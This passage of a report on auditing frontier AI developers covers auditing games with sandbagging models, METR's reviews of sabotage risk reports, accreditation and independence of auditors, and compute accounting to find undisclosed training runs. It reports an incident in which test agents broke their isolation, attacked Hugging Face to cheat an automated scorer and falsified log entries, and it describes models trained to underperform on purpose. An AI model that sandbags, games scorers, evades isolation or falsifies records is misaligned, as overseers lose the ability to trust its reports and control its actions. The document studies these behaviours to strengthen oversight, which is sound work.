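The success rate in an auditing game isn't an estimate of how many real problems auditors catch, because planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and nobody knows which effect is larger. They may be easier to find because a short burst of extra training on one behaviour leaves traces that interpretability tools can detect, while a flaw that emerges over months of ordinary training may be more diffuse. But they can also be harder to find. The UK AISI red team directly trained its sandbagging models to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that was not trained to underperform but deliberately failed a test might reveal this in its written reasoning.

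Games also probably contain a far higher share of flawed models than auditors meet at work. An auditor might catch 90 per cent of flawed models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones. If half the models in a game are flawed, nine out of ten of the models this auditor flags will be flawed. If only one real model in 50 has the flaw, about one in six will be. Developers would soon stop listening to an auditor who was wrong that often, even though the auditor is equally skilled in both cases.

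We learn more from a team's failure in a game than from its success. A team that misses a crude planted flaw will probably miss a subtle natural one. Finding the planted flaw shows only that the team can find flaws of that kind when it knows someone may have planted one.

### Three engagements without an answer key

In a real audit, nobody can check the auditor's findings against a known answer, so readers have to judge the auditor by what it saw, how long it had and whether it could have noticed a mistake.

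METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports are the longest-running example. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the drafts with and without redactions, along with other material, and agreed with the overall assessment. METR was reviewing a written argument, which rested partly on Anthropic's pre-release audits. Three months later, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind test of a light version of those audits and showed that they can catch a model that doesn't hide its sabotage. Neither the review nor the blind test shows whether the audits would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

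METR reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in two rounds. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the 11 February version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how its review had changed. It also promised a further review if the public version differed enough to affect its opinions. METR (2026) followed the same procedure in May for a report on automated research. Naming the exact draft is good practice, because a developer could otherwise rewrite a report after the reviewer has endorsed it.

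In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, using the ordinary developer interface with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more errors. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, though o3 did well. Each company learned something that its own tests had missed. But the two companies are competitors, not independent auditors, and neither had access to the other's records, staff or unreleased models. Each had also developed its tests on its own models, which makes the comparisons hard to interpret.

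The third engagement investigated a past incident, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, investigating seven agreed questions about the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on a test. The Redwood researcher's summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

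For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, it provided 1,196, chosen by a simpler and broader search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript that had produced each one, and estimated from the results that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. Any auditor who depends on a developer's selection of records should run a similar check.

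About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsifications that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but auditors can no longer assume that an honest developer's logs are accurate.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, the origins of the behaviour in training, or whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. The investigators could not query the main model involved. They also did not see OpenAI's own report, published the same day, so they could not vouch for it. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed. METR admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

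### How far AI can make up for the shortage of auditors

The Hugging Face investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and AI analysts built on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They also made mistakes that the investigators took a while to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one didn't make clear that the conduct it described was plainly malicious and deceptive. They wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting what mattered most. The investigators expect that some errors remain.

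GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but aren't confident they would have noticed. An auditor should use another developer's model as a check where confidentiality terms allow.

A stronger model's findings still need checking. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 small statistical models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left the other eight clean. GPT-6 Astra could only query the models, and it audited each one three times. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. But of the reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of those were real but tiny, but the program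 could find no trace of 15 per cent of all the checkable problems. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem.

These models were simple, with 25 inputs, and the prompt named the three kinds of flaw, so an AI auditor would probably do worse on a frontier model with an unknown flaw. A conventional script written for the task found all 24 flaws. When auditors know exactly which flaws to look for, ordinary software may be cheaper and more reliable.

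AI assistance doesn't make everyone a good auditor. In an experiment described in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in AI systems with and without AI help. With help, the average share of successful attempts rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. Thirty people improved, six got worse, and the other 35 never succeeded.

AI systems can already do much of the searching, test-writing and reading in an audit, but people still have to decide which findings are real and how much they matter. As a rough illustration, suppose that searching and reading make up half the work of an audit, that AI cuts this half by 80 per cent, and that checking the AI's output adds a tenth of the original workload. The audit then takes 70 per cent as much human work, and the estimate for six AAL-2 audits falls from 50 to 100 person-years to 35 to 70. The savings would be mostly in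 junior work, but the shortage is worst among people who can lead an audit.

Computing also becomes a significant expense. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $22,000 for each person-day on site. By comparison, an auditor at $500,000 a year costs about $2,000 per working day. Auditors who want to pay for their own analysis will need budgets much larger than their staff costs.

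### A proficiency test for auditors

Medical laboratories regularly receive samples whose contents an outside body already knows, and have to report what they find. Auditors of frontier AI could take a similar test, and a regulator could require it for a licence.

A test with five models, like the games described above, is too small. Even a strong team would often fail if it had to classify three flawed and two clean models perfectly. A fairer test might use 12 flawed and 12 clean models, and require the team to find at least nine of the flaws while flagging at most two of the clean models. This table gives the chance of passing each test, assuming that results on different models are independent.

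| Team | Finds each flaw | Flags each clean model | Passes with 24 models | Perfect score on five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% of the time | 5% of the time | 96% | 66% |
| Middling | 70% | 15% | 36% | 25% |
| Weak | 50% | 30% | 2% | 6% |

The test needs clean models so that a team that finds all 12 flaws by flagging everything still fails. Some of the clean models should have harmless oddities, since these misled the UK AISI blue team. The examiners should also plant flaws by several training methods, because *AuditBench* agents that did well on one kind of model often did badly on another. The examiners will need new models for each round, as the answers to old ones will leak.

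Time is the main constraint. The UK AISI blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model. At that rate, a test of 24 models would take one person about 29 weeks. With a limit of eight person-hours per model, a team of five could finish in a week, but the examiners would have to choose flaws that a good team can find in that time.

Auditors should have to do more than name the flawed models, since they could do that by luck. To win Taylor and colleagues' game, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for each sandbagger and at 50 per cent or less for each harmless model, and a referee had to rate its evidence at least four out of seven for clarity. A proficiency test could use the same rule. When auditors report an unexpected problem, referees should also test the model for it before counting it as a false alarm, since the red team may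 not know about every flaw in its own models.

All of these experiments tested models, but an audit also covers the company. Examiners could add a file on an invented developer, with release checklists, training logs and meeting minutes, and brief actors to play its staff. In one file, the logs might show that training continued for three weeks after the safety tests. In another, the dates would match but the minutes would be badly written, and a good auditor would not report that as a problem. This part of the test would be cheap to prepare, and accountants and lawyers could take it alongside the engineers.

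Examiners should also compare teams' results. If two teams each flag half of the 24 models and agree on 20, their agreement is 83 per cent, but they would agree on about half by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low value across many competent teams would suggest that the method is unreliable, even if most of the teams pass.

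The same comparison is useful in real audits, where nobody knows how many problems exist. If a second team repeats an audit with the same access, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. If one team finds 12 problems, the other finds 10 and eight are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together the teams have found 14, so they may have missed one. If only four are the same, the estimate rises to 30, of which they have found 18.

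This estimate is too low when both teams find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones, which is more likely when they use AI tools. In Liu and Yang's experiment, all three runs on each flawed model found the planted flaw, except for one flaw that all three missed. A second team should therefore use different AI models and methods from the first, and should not see the first team's findings until it has written down its own.

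## Accrediting auditors and keeping them independent

A team that passes a proficiency test can find hidden flaws, but it may not report them if the developer pays its fees or might soon hire its members. Accreditation is supposed to ensure that auditors are both competent and impartial. The accrediting authority assesses both qualities and can later withdraw its approval.

### From a certified person to a national authority

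In older fields, auditors work within a chain of checks that runs from the individual to the firm to a national authority.

Individual auditors take an exam run by a certifying body. ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, lets these bodies decide what the exam covers but regulates how they run it. They must analyse what the job involves, show that the exam measures the necessary skills fairly and consistently, and keep the exam separate from any training they sell. Certificates expire unless renewed, and certifying bodies must be able to withdraw them for misconduct.

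Firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, must themselves meet a different standard, ISO/IEC 42006. It came out in July 2025 and adds requirements for AI to the general rules for certifying management systems. A firm must show that its audit teams understand AI technology and its risks, and must allow enough time for each audit. Under the general rules, it can't sell a client advice on the management system it certifies. Anyone who has given the client such advice should normally stay off the audit for two years afterward.

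A national accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, checks the organisations that certify people and companies. Its assessors read these organisations' files and watch some of their staff at work, and the body can suspend their accreditation. Accreditation bodies in different countries also assess one another, which helps customers trust certificates from abroad.

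Nobody in this chain normally repeats the audit. ANAB might confirm that a firm sent qualified people, spent enough days on site and kept good notes, and still not notice that a model had underperformed on purpose and the team had missed it.

### What existing certificates test

In 2025 ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, launched the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), one of the few AI certificates aimed at auditors. Applicants must already hold an audit qualification, such as ISACA's own certificate for IT auditors or an accountancy licence. Of the exam's 90 multiple-choice questions, about a third cover governance and risk, nearly half cover how organisations build and run AI systems, and the rest cover audit techniques. Courses for lead auditors of ISO/IEC 42001 usually last about five days and concentrate on the management system.

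These are sensible qualifications for checking how a bank uses AI. They don't require a candidate to bring out a model's hidden abilities, spot cheating in a transcript or judge whether three more weeks of training could have changed a safety result. They properly test only one of the nine skills that a frontier audit team needs, organisational audit, and test a few others at a basic level. A researcher who has spent years testing frontier models can't earn the AAIA without first getting an audit qualification.

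Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 has the same limitation for firms. It would show that a firm can assess a developer's management system, which is a useful part of an Illinois audit, but not that anyone there can test a model for dangerous abilities.

### Registries, licences and inspectors

A registry is a public list of auditors. It helps a state find auditors and, if the law allows, remove them from the list, but being listed shows competence only if applicants have to prove it. Under a licensing system, auditors must prove their competence before they may practise. Certification is usually voluntary, so people without a certificate can still sell their services. An oversight body can also inspect finished audits.

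| Design | What an auditor has to show | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's registry | Registration, with standards to come from working groups | Enacted in 2026 | May list auditors before anyone can test them |
| Virginia's licence | Undecided | Under study | Could conflict with other states' rules |
| Britain's roadmap | Adherence to a code of ethics and, later, certified skills | Government plan from 2025 | Voluntary |
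| Tiered accreditation | Basic knowledge, plus an endorsement for each speciality | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Evaluators might end up examining one another |
| Oversight body modelled on the PCAOB | Good work in audits that inspectors choose | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Needs a law, steady funding and protection from politics |

The British government published its roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. The government had counted 524 firms selling some form of AI assurance in Britain, of which only 84 specialised in it. It considered certifying people, certifying audit methods and accrediting firms, and chose to start with people because standards for the methods were immature. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and an £11 million fund for new assurance tools. Professional certification was a later goal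 without a firm date, so a British certificate is unlikely to be ready in time for the first Illinois audits. The certificate would also cover AI assurance in general, a much broader trade than frontier auditing.

The tiered programme that Brundage and colleagues propose fits frontier AI better. Every accredited auditor would know the basics of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then earn endorsements in areas such as capability evaluation, alignment, information security or biosecurity. Firms would earn accreditation by having qualified staff and quality-control systems. Governments could require accreditation for any firm that audits AI systems they buy. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit.

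The proposal leaves the "AI evaluation ecosystem" to set up this programme. Evaluators know best what the exam should contain, but they have an interest in making it easy for themselves and hard for newcomers. Accreditors from outside the field should therefore at least approve the pass mark.

### Enron and the inspector it led to

Transparency Coalition cites the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. In 2000 it earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, and around 100 of its staff worked in Enron's building. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took the expert off Enron matters.

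Those fees came to less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so a limit on the firm's income from any one client would not have flagged Enron. But the partner in charge of the audit worked almost entirely on Enron.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, limited how long a partner can lead the same audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission urged Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but it did not, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

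The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It is the only American regulator legally required to publish a report on each inspection it conducts. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. These details are from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

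| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Auditors of brokerage firms did worse. Inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the audits they checked in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

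A deficient audit doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors also mostly choose audits that look risky, so the average audit is probably better than the ones they inspect. Still, financial auditors often fail to gather enough evidence, even though they have licences, detailed standards and regular inspections. Frontier AI auditors have none of these, so they are unlikely to do better at first.

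The Big Four's improvement in 2025 may not be real either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a large improvement happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can also challenge a draft report in private, so the public can't tell whether the board removed any findings. The post calls this explanation speculative, and EY credits its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the board also punished auditors less. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026), it brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half.

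An oversight body for AI would need protection from this kind of pressure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint its board, that many board members come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and that its funding come from varied sources. It could also publish every draft finding it later drops, along with its reason for dropping it, after removing confidential details.

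The body should inspect every audit, because there are too few to sample. If six developers each have one audit a year, a single bad one means a deficiency rate of 17 per cent, and a sample of two could easily miss it. The body should not tell auditors in advance which parts of their work it will check. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in a case that involved staff using stolen lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

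### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay and assign auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors.

This system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, and some auditors were evidently inventing their readings.

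Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half to go through a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20 per cent of the auditor's readings.
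- In the second year, auditors' fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

The researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the rechecks put the figure at 59 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

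The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a better choice of firms.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' own research centre. A few extremely dirty plants influenced the average, and capping the highest readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

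Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part of the system contributed, because they introduced three of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, and software now chooses the auditors.

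Some of this should carry over to AI, because auditors whom developers choose and pay have a similar reason to be lenient. Gujarat's experience suggests that certificates and the threat of losing them are not enough to overcome it. But much of an AI audit depends on judgement, whereas an engineer can recheck a pollution reading in a day. Paying AI auditors for agreeing with a second team could therefore also encourage both to give the safest conventional answer. It would be better to pay a fixed fee and use the rechecks to decide who keeps their accreditation.

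More honest audits might also change AI developers' behaviour less than they changed the behaviour of Gujarat's factories. The regulator there often threatened the worst polluters with closure or cut off their electricity, whereas the largest developers can easily afford the fines in Illinois.

### The dispute over METR's ties

Most people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or know people who do. These ties became a public controversy in September 2026, after METR had investigated the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei had offered embedded evaluators.

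*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had just left for METR. Critics also objected to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work.

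METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards of financial auditing.

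The money may also reach evaluators indirectly. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react to the same arrangement in the oil industry.

METR's reply rules out the most direct conflict of interest, and its public disagreement with Anthropic in November is some evidence that these ties don't determine its conclusions. But an evaluator that takes no funding can still receive other support. OpenAI supplied free computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that METR wasn't paying for the models that hackers ran with its stolen key either, although the bill came to $600,000. Evaluators should disclose the market price of free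 credits and who gave them.

Under METR's policy on conflicts of interest, staff write down all the details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good test, but it is weaker because METR applies it to itself. An independent panel could apply it instead and publish its answer before the work begins.

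The alternatives people suggested in September have worse conflicts of interest or less experience. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, but they are direct competitors. Large consulting firms have more staff and more clients, but they want to sell AI services. Accenture, whose specialist AI business evaluates Anthropic's models, set up a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell Claude to large companies. That arrangement resembles Andersen's position at Enron more closely than METR's shared office does.

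### Comparing the remedies

Each of the usual remedies for conflicts of interest works differently in a field with so few clients and experts.

| Remedy | What it does | Difficulty in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Stops a developer from rewarding or punishing its auditor through fees | Somebody has to run the pool, and it doesn't guarantee access |
| Random assignment | Stops developers from shopping for a lenient auditor | Few qualified teams, some with conflicts |
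| Cooling-off periods | Reduce loyalty to a former employer and hopes of a future job | May exclude many of the best specialists |
| Revenue caps | Limit dependence on one client | Specialist firms may be unable to comply |
| Disclosure | Lets readers judge the conflict for themselves | Doesn't remove the conflict |

Caps on the share of revenue an auditor can earn from one client are the independence rule least suited to frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees, and that frontier auditors may need a higher limit. A firm whose only work was auditing all six developers for equal fees would get 16.7 per cent of its revenue from each, exceeding both limits. A firm with one $2.4 million audit would need total revenue of at least $16 million to meet the 15 per cent limit.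 Accenture, with annual revenue of about $70 billion, would easily meet either limit despite its business with Anthropic. A better rule would be based on how much the lead auditor's own pay and career depend on the client, and would ban the firm from selling the client other services.

A cooling-off period should bar most auditors only from auditing their former employer, because a ban on auditing any developer shrinks the pool much more. Suppose 30 people are qualified for a task, and 18 of them left one of the six developers in the past two years, three from each. If they can't audit their former employer for two years, 27 people are still available for each audit. If they can't audit any developer, only 12 are. The lead auditor should meet the broader rule, since someone can also be biased against a former employer's rivals.

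People with conflicts of interest can still contribute to an audit. According to Bak-Coleman, American cardiology associations let experts with ties to a company discuss a competing product but not vote on the recommendations. An audit team could similarly let a recent OpenAI employee explain how the company's training logs work, but not decide what the report says about them. Brundage and colleagues would allow such people to work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly, so banning shareholders from the whole team would exclude some people for years.

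Conflicts of interest involving a developer's competitors also need rules. Anthropic invested in 2025 in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman points out that the AEF-1 standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but that the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A sensible rule would treat control by a competitor the same way as control by the developer.

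Disclosing conflicts of interest is easy and every auditor should do it, but it can backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that advisers who had to disclose a conflict gave more biased advice, and that the people they advised didn't discount that advice enough.

Pooled funding and random assignment would do the most to keep auditors independent, especially together. Developers could still choose auditors they expected to be lenient if there were only a pool, and could bargain over fees if there were only random assignment. They could pay into the pool in proportion to their revenue. If six audits cost $50 million a year, the top of the earlier estimate, and an oversight body with 20 staff cost another $10 million, each developer would pay $10 million on average. The PCAOB already relies on a similar levy, though the money pays for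 inspections, not audits. Companies and brokerages pay it $306 million a year after a cut of 18.4 per cent, according to Canadian Accountant.

A public body should run the pool, since a developers' association could favour lenient auditors just as a single developer could. Insurers could also provide money, because they want to know how likely a claim is. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million loses no more from a $10 billion disaster than from a $100 million accident, so it has little reason to fund work on the worst risks. Brundage and colleagues didn't recommend a particular arrangement, but they wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Illinois still lets developers choose their own auditors.

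Random assignment would need some changes for AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn a client's business, and three years seems reasonable for a frontier developer. The body assigning auditors would first exclude any team with a serious conflict of interest. Each developer could reject one team for a stated reason, such as that team's work for a close rival, but could not dismiss its auditor during the three years. If it could, the auditor might lose access for displeasing the developer, even if someone else paid the fees.

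### Would accreditation come too early?

Accreditation could shut out the small specialist groups that do much of the best work. If paperwork, insurance and a quality manager cost $300,000 a year, they would take up less than 4 per cent of METR's reported $8.2 million budget but 12 per cent of a $2.5 million budget at a five-person group. Small auditors may also avoid the riskiest systems, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them.

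Financial auditing offers evidence both for and against this worry. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms had left the American market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left tended to do worse work than those that stayed, so the stricter rules seem to have raised average quality. That might not happen in AI, where a five-person group may include some of the few people who can test for a particular danger. Such a group should be able to earn an endorsement in its speciality and work under an accredited lead auditor, who would carry the insurance and handle the paperwork.

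The danger of locking in weak methods is more serious. A rule that set a token limit for cyber tests, for example, could soon make every accredited auditor underestimate what models can do. Temporary rules also tend to last. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the accounting profession's existing standards on an interim basis, and some of them were still in force 20 years later.

However, this objection applies to accrediting methods rather than auditors. Rules requiring auditors to avoid conflicts of interest, protect confidentiality, keep evidence and disclose any limits on their access won't become obsolete when a new model comes out, and regulators could impose them before the first Illinois audits. For technical skill, regulators could start with two-year provisional accreditation based on a practical test with new problems each time. Any requirement to use a particular method should lapse after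 a year unless the oversight body votes to renew it.

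## Accounting for compute and checking training runs

Even a competent and independent auditor can test only the models it knows about. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts of its models' progress that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Anthropic disclosed these models voluntarily. To find undisclosed models, an auditor can count compute, because training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

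The auditor compares the developer's total computing capacity with the amount used by the jobs the developer reports, and investigates any difference. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that if the verified jobs add up to the total capacity, the developer had none left for another large training run.

The comparison can fail in two ways, which *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) describes in terms borrowed from arms control. The count lacks completeness if it omits some chips, and it lacks correctness if listed chips did something other than what the developer declared. Chip invoices, cloud contracts and electricity bills help to establish completeness. Correctness is harder to establish because a chip training a secret model looks much like one training a declared model.

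Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation and says that embedded evaluators will monitor this measure.

### Two estimates of the same run

An auditor can estimate the size of a training run from the model or from the hardware. The estimate from the model is:

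> operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, the auditor counts only the parameters in use.

The estimate from the hardware is:

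> operations ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Peak speed depends on the number format. Many chips do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an auditor who assumes the wrong format can be wrong by a factor of two.

Suppose a developer declares a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26 operations. The developer used 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation. Together the chips performed 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so the run should have taken about 29 days.

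The cluster's job records, however, show that the run occupied the chips for 36 days. Either utilisation was only 32 per cent, or the chips were doing something else for seven of those days. Seven days is enough for another run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the size at which the EU presumes that a model poses serious risks.

Chips may do more computation than the developer declared for innocent reasons, such as losing work in crashes or repeating calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 operations in which the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. Training software usually logs how many tokens it processes each second, and these logs can resolve the discrepancy. If the log shows about 13 million tokens a second for 29 days and nothing for the other seven, the auditor should ask what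 the chips were doing that week.

### What could hide in the unexplained part

At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips can do about 1.26 × 10^27 operations in a year. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 8 per cent of that. If the auditor can't account for 8 per cent of the year's capacity, it can't rule out a secret run of that size. If it can account for all but 5 per cent, the largest run that could be hidden is about 6 × 10^25 operations.

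Larger developers need more accurate records. For a developer with a million chips, a training run of 10^26 operations uses only 0.8 per cent of a year's capacity, so a 5 per cent gap in the records could leave six runs of that size unaccounted for.

Utilisation is the main source of error. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that it can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, though training runs commonly reach about 50 per cent. They suggest converting declared work into chip-hours:

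> chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

At the true utilisation of 40 per cent, a run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours. If the auditor assumes 50 per cent, the formula accounts for only 56 million of them, and an honest developer appears to be hiding compute. If the auditor accepts a claim of 30 per cent, the formula gives 93 million, which leaves 23 million chip-hours free for undeclared work. A developer that understated its utilisation this way across all its work for a year could hide a quarter of its capacity, enough for three runs of 10^26 operations.

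More records don't necessarily make an estimate of compute more accurate. If 12 monthly totals each had an independent error of 5 per cent, the error for the year would be only about 1.4 per cent. But if a wrong assumption about utilisation put every total off by 5 per cent in the same direction, the error for the year would still be 5 per cent.

Accountants avoid much of the problem with monetary unit sampling. They pick individual dollars at random from a ledger and check the transaction each one belongs to, so larger transactions are more likely to be checked. An auditor could likewise pick chip-hours at random and find out what each chip was doing. The table shows how many chip-hours the auditor would have to check for a 95 per cent chance of hitting a secret run at least once, given the run's share of all chip-hours.

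| Secret run | Developer's chips | Share of the year's chip-hours | Chip-hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 100,000 | 7.9% | 37 |
| 10^26 operations | 1 million | 0.79% | 377 |
| 10^25 operations | 100,000 | 0.79% | 377 |
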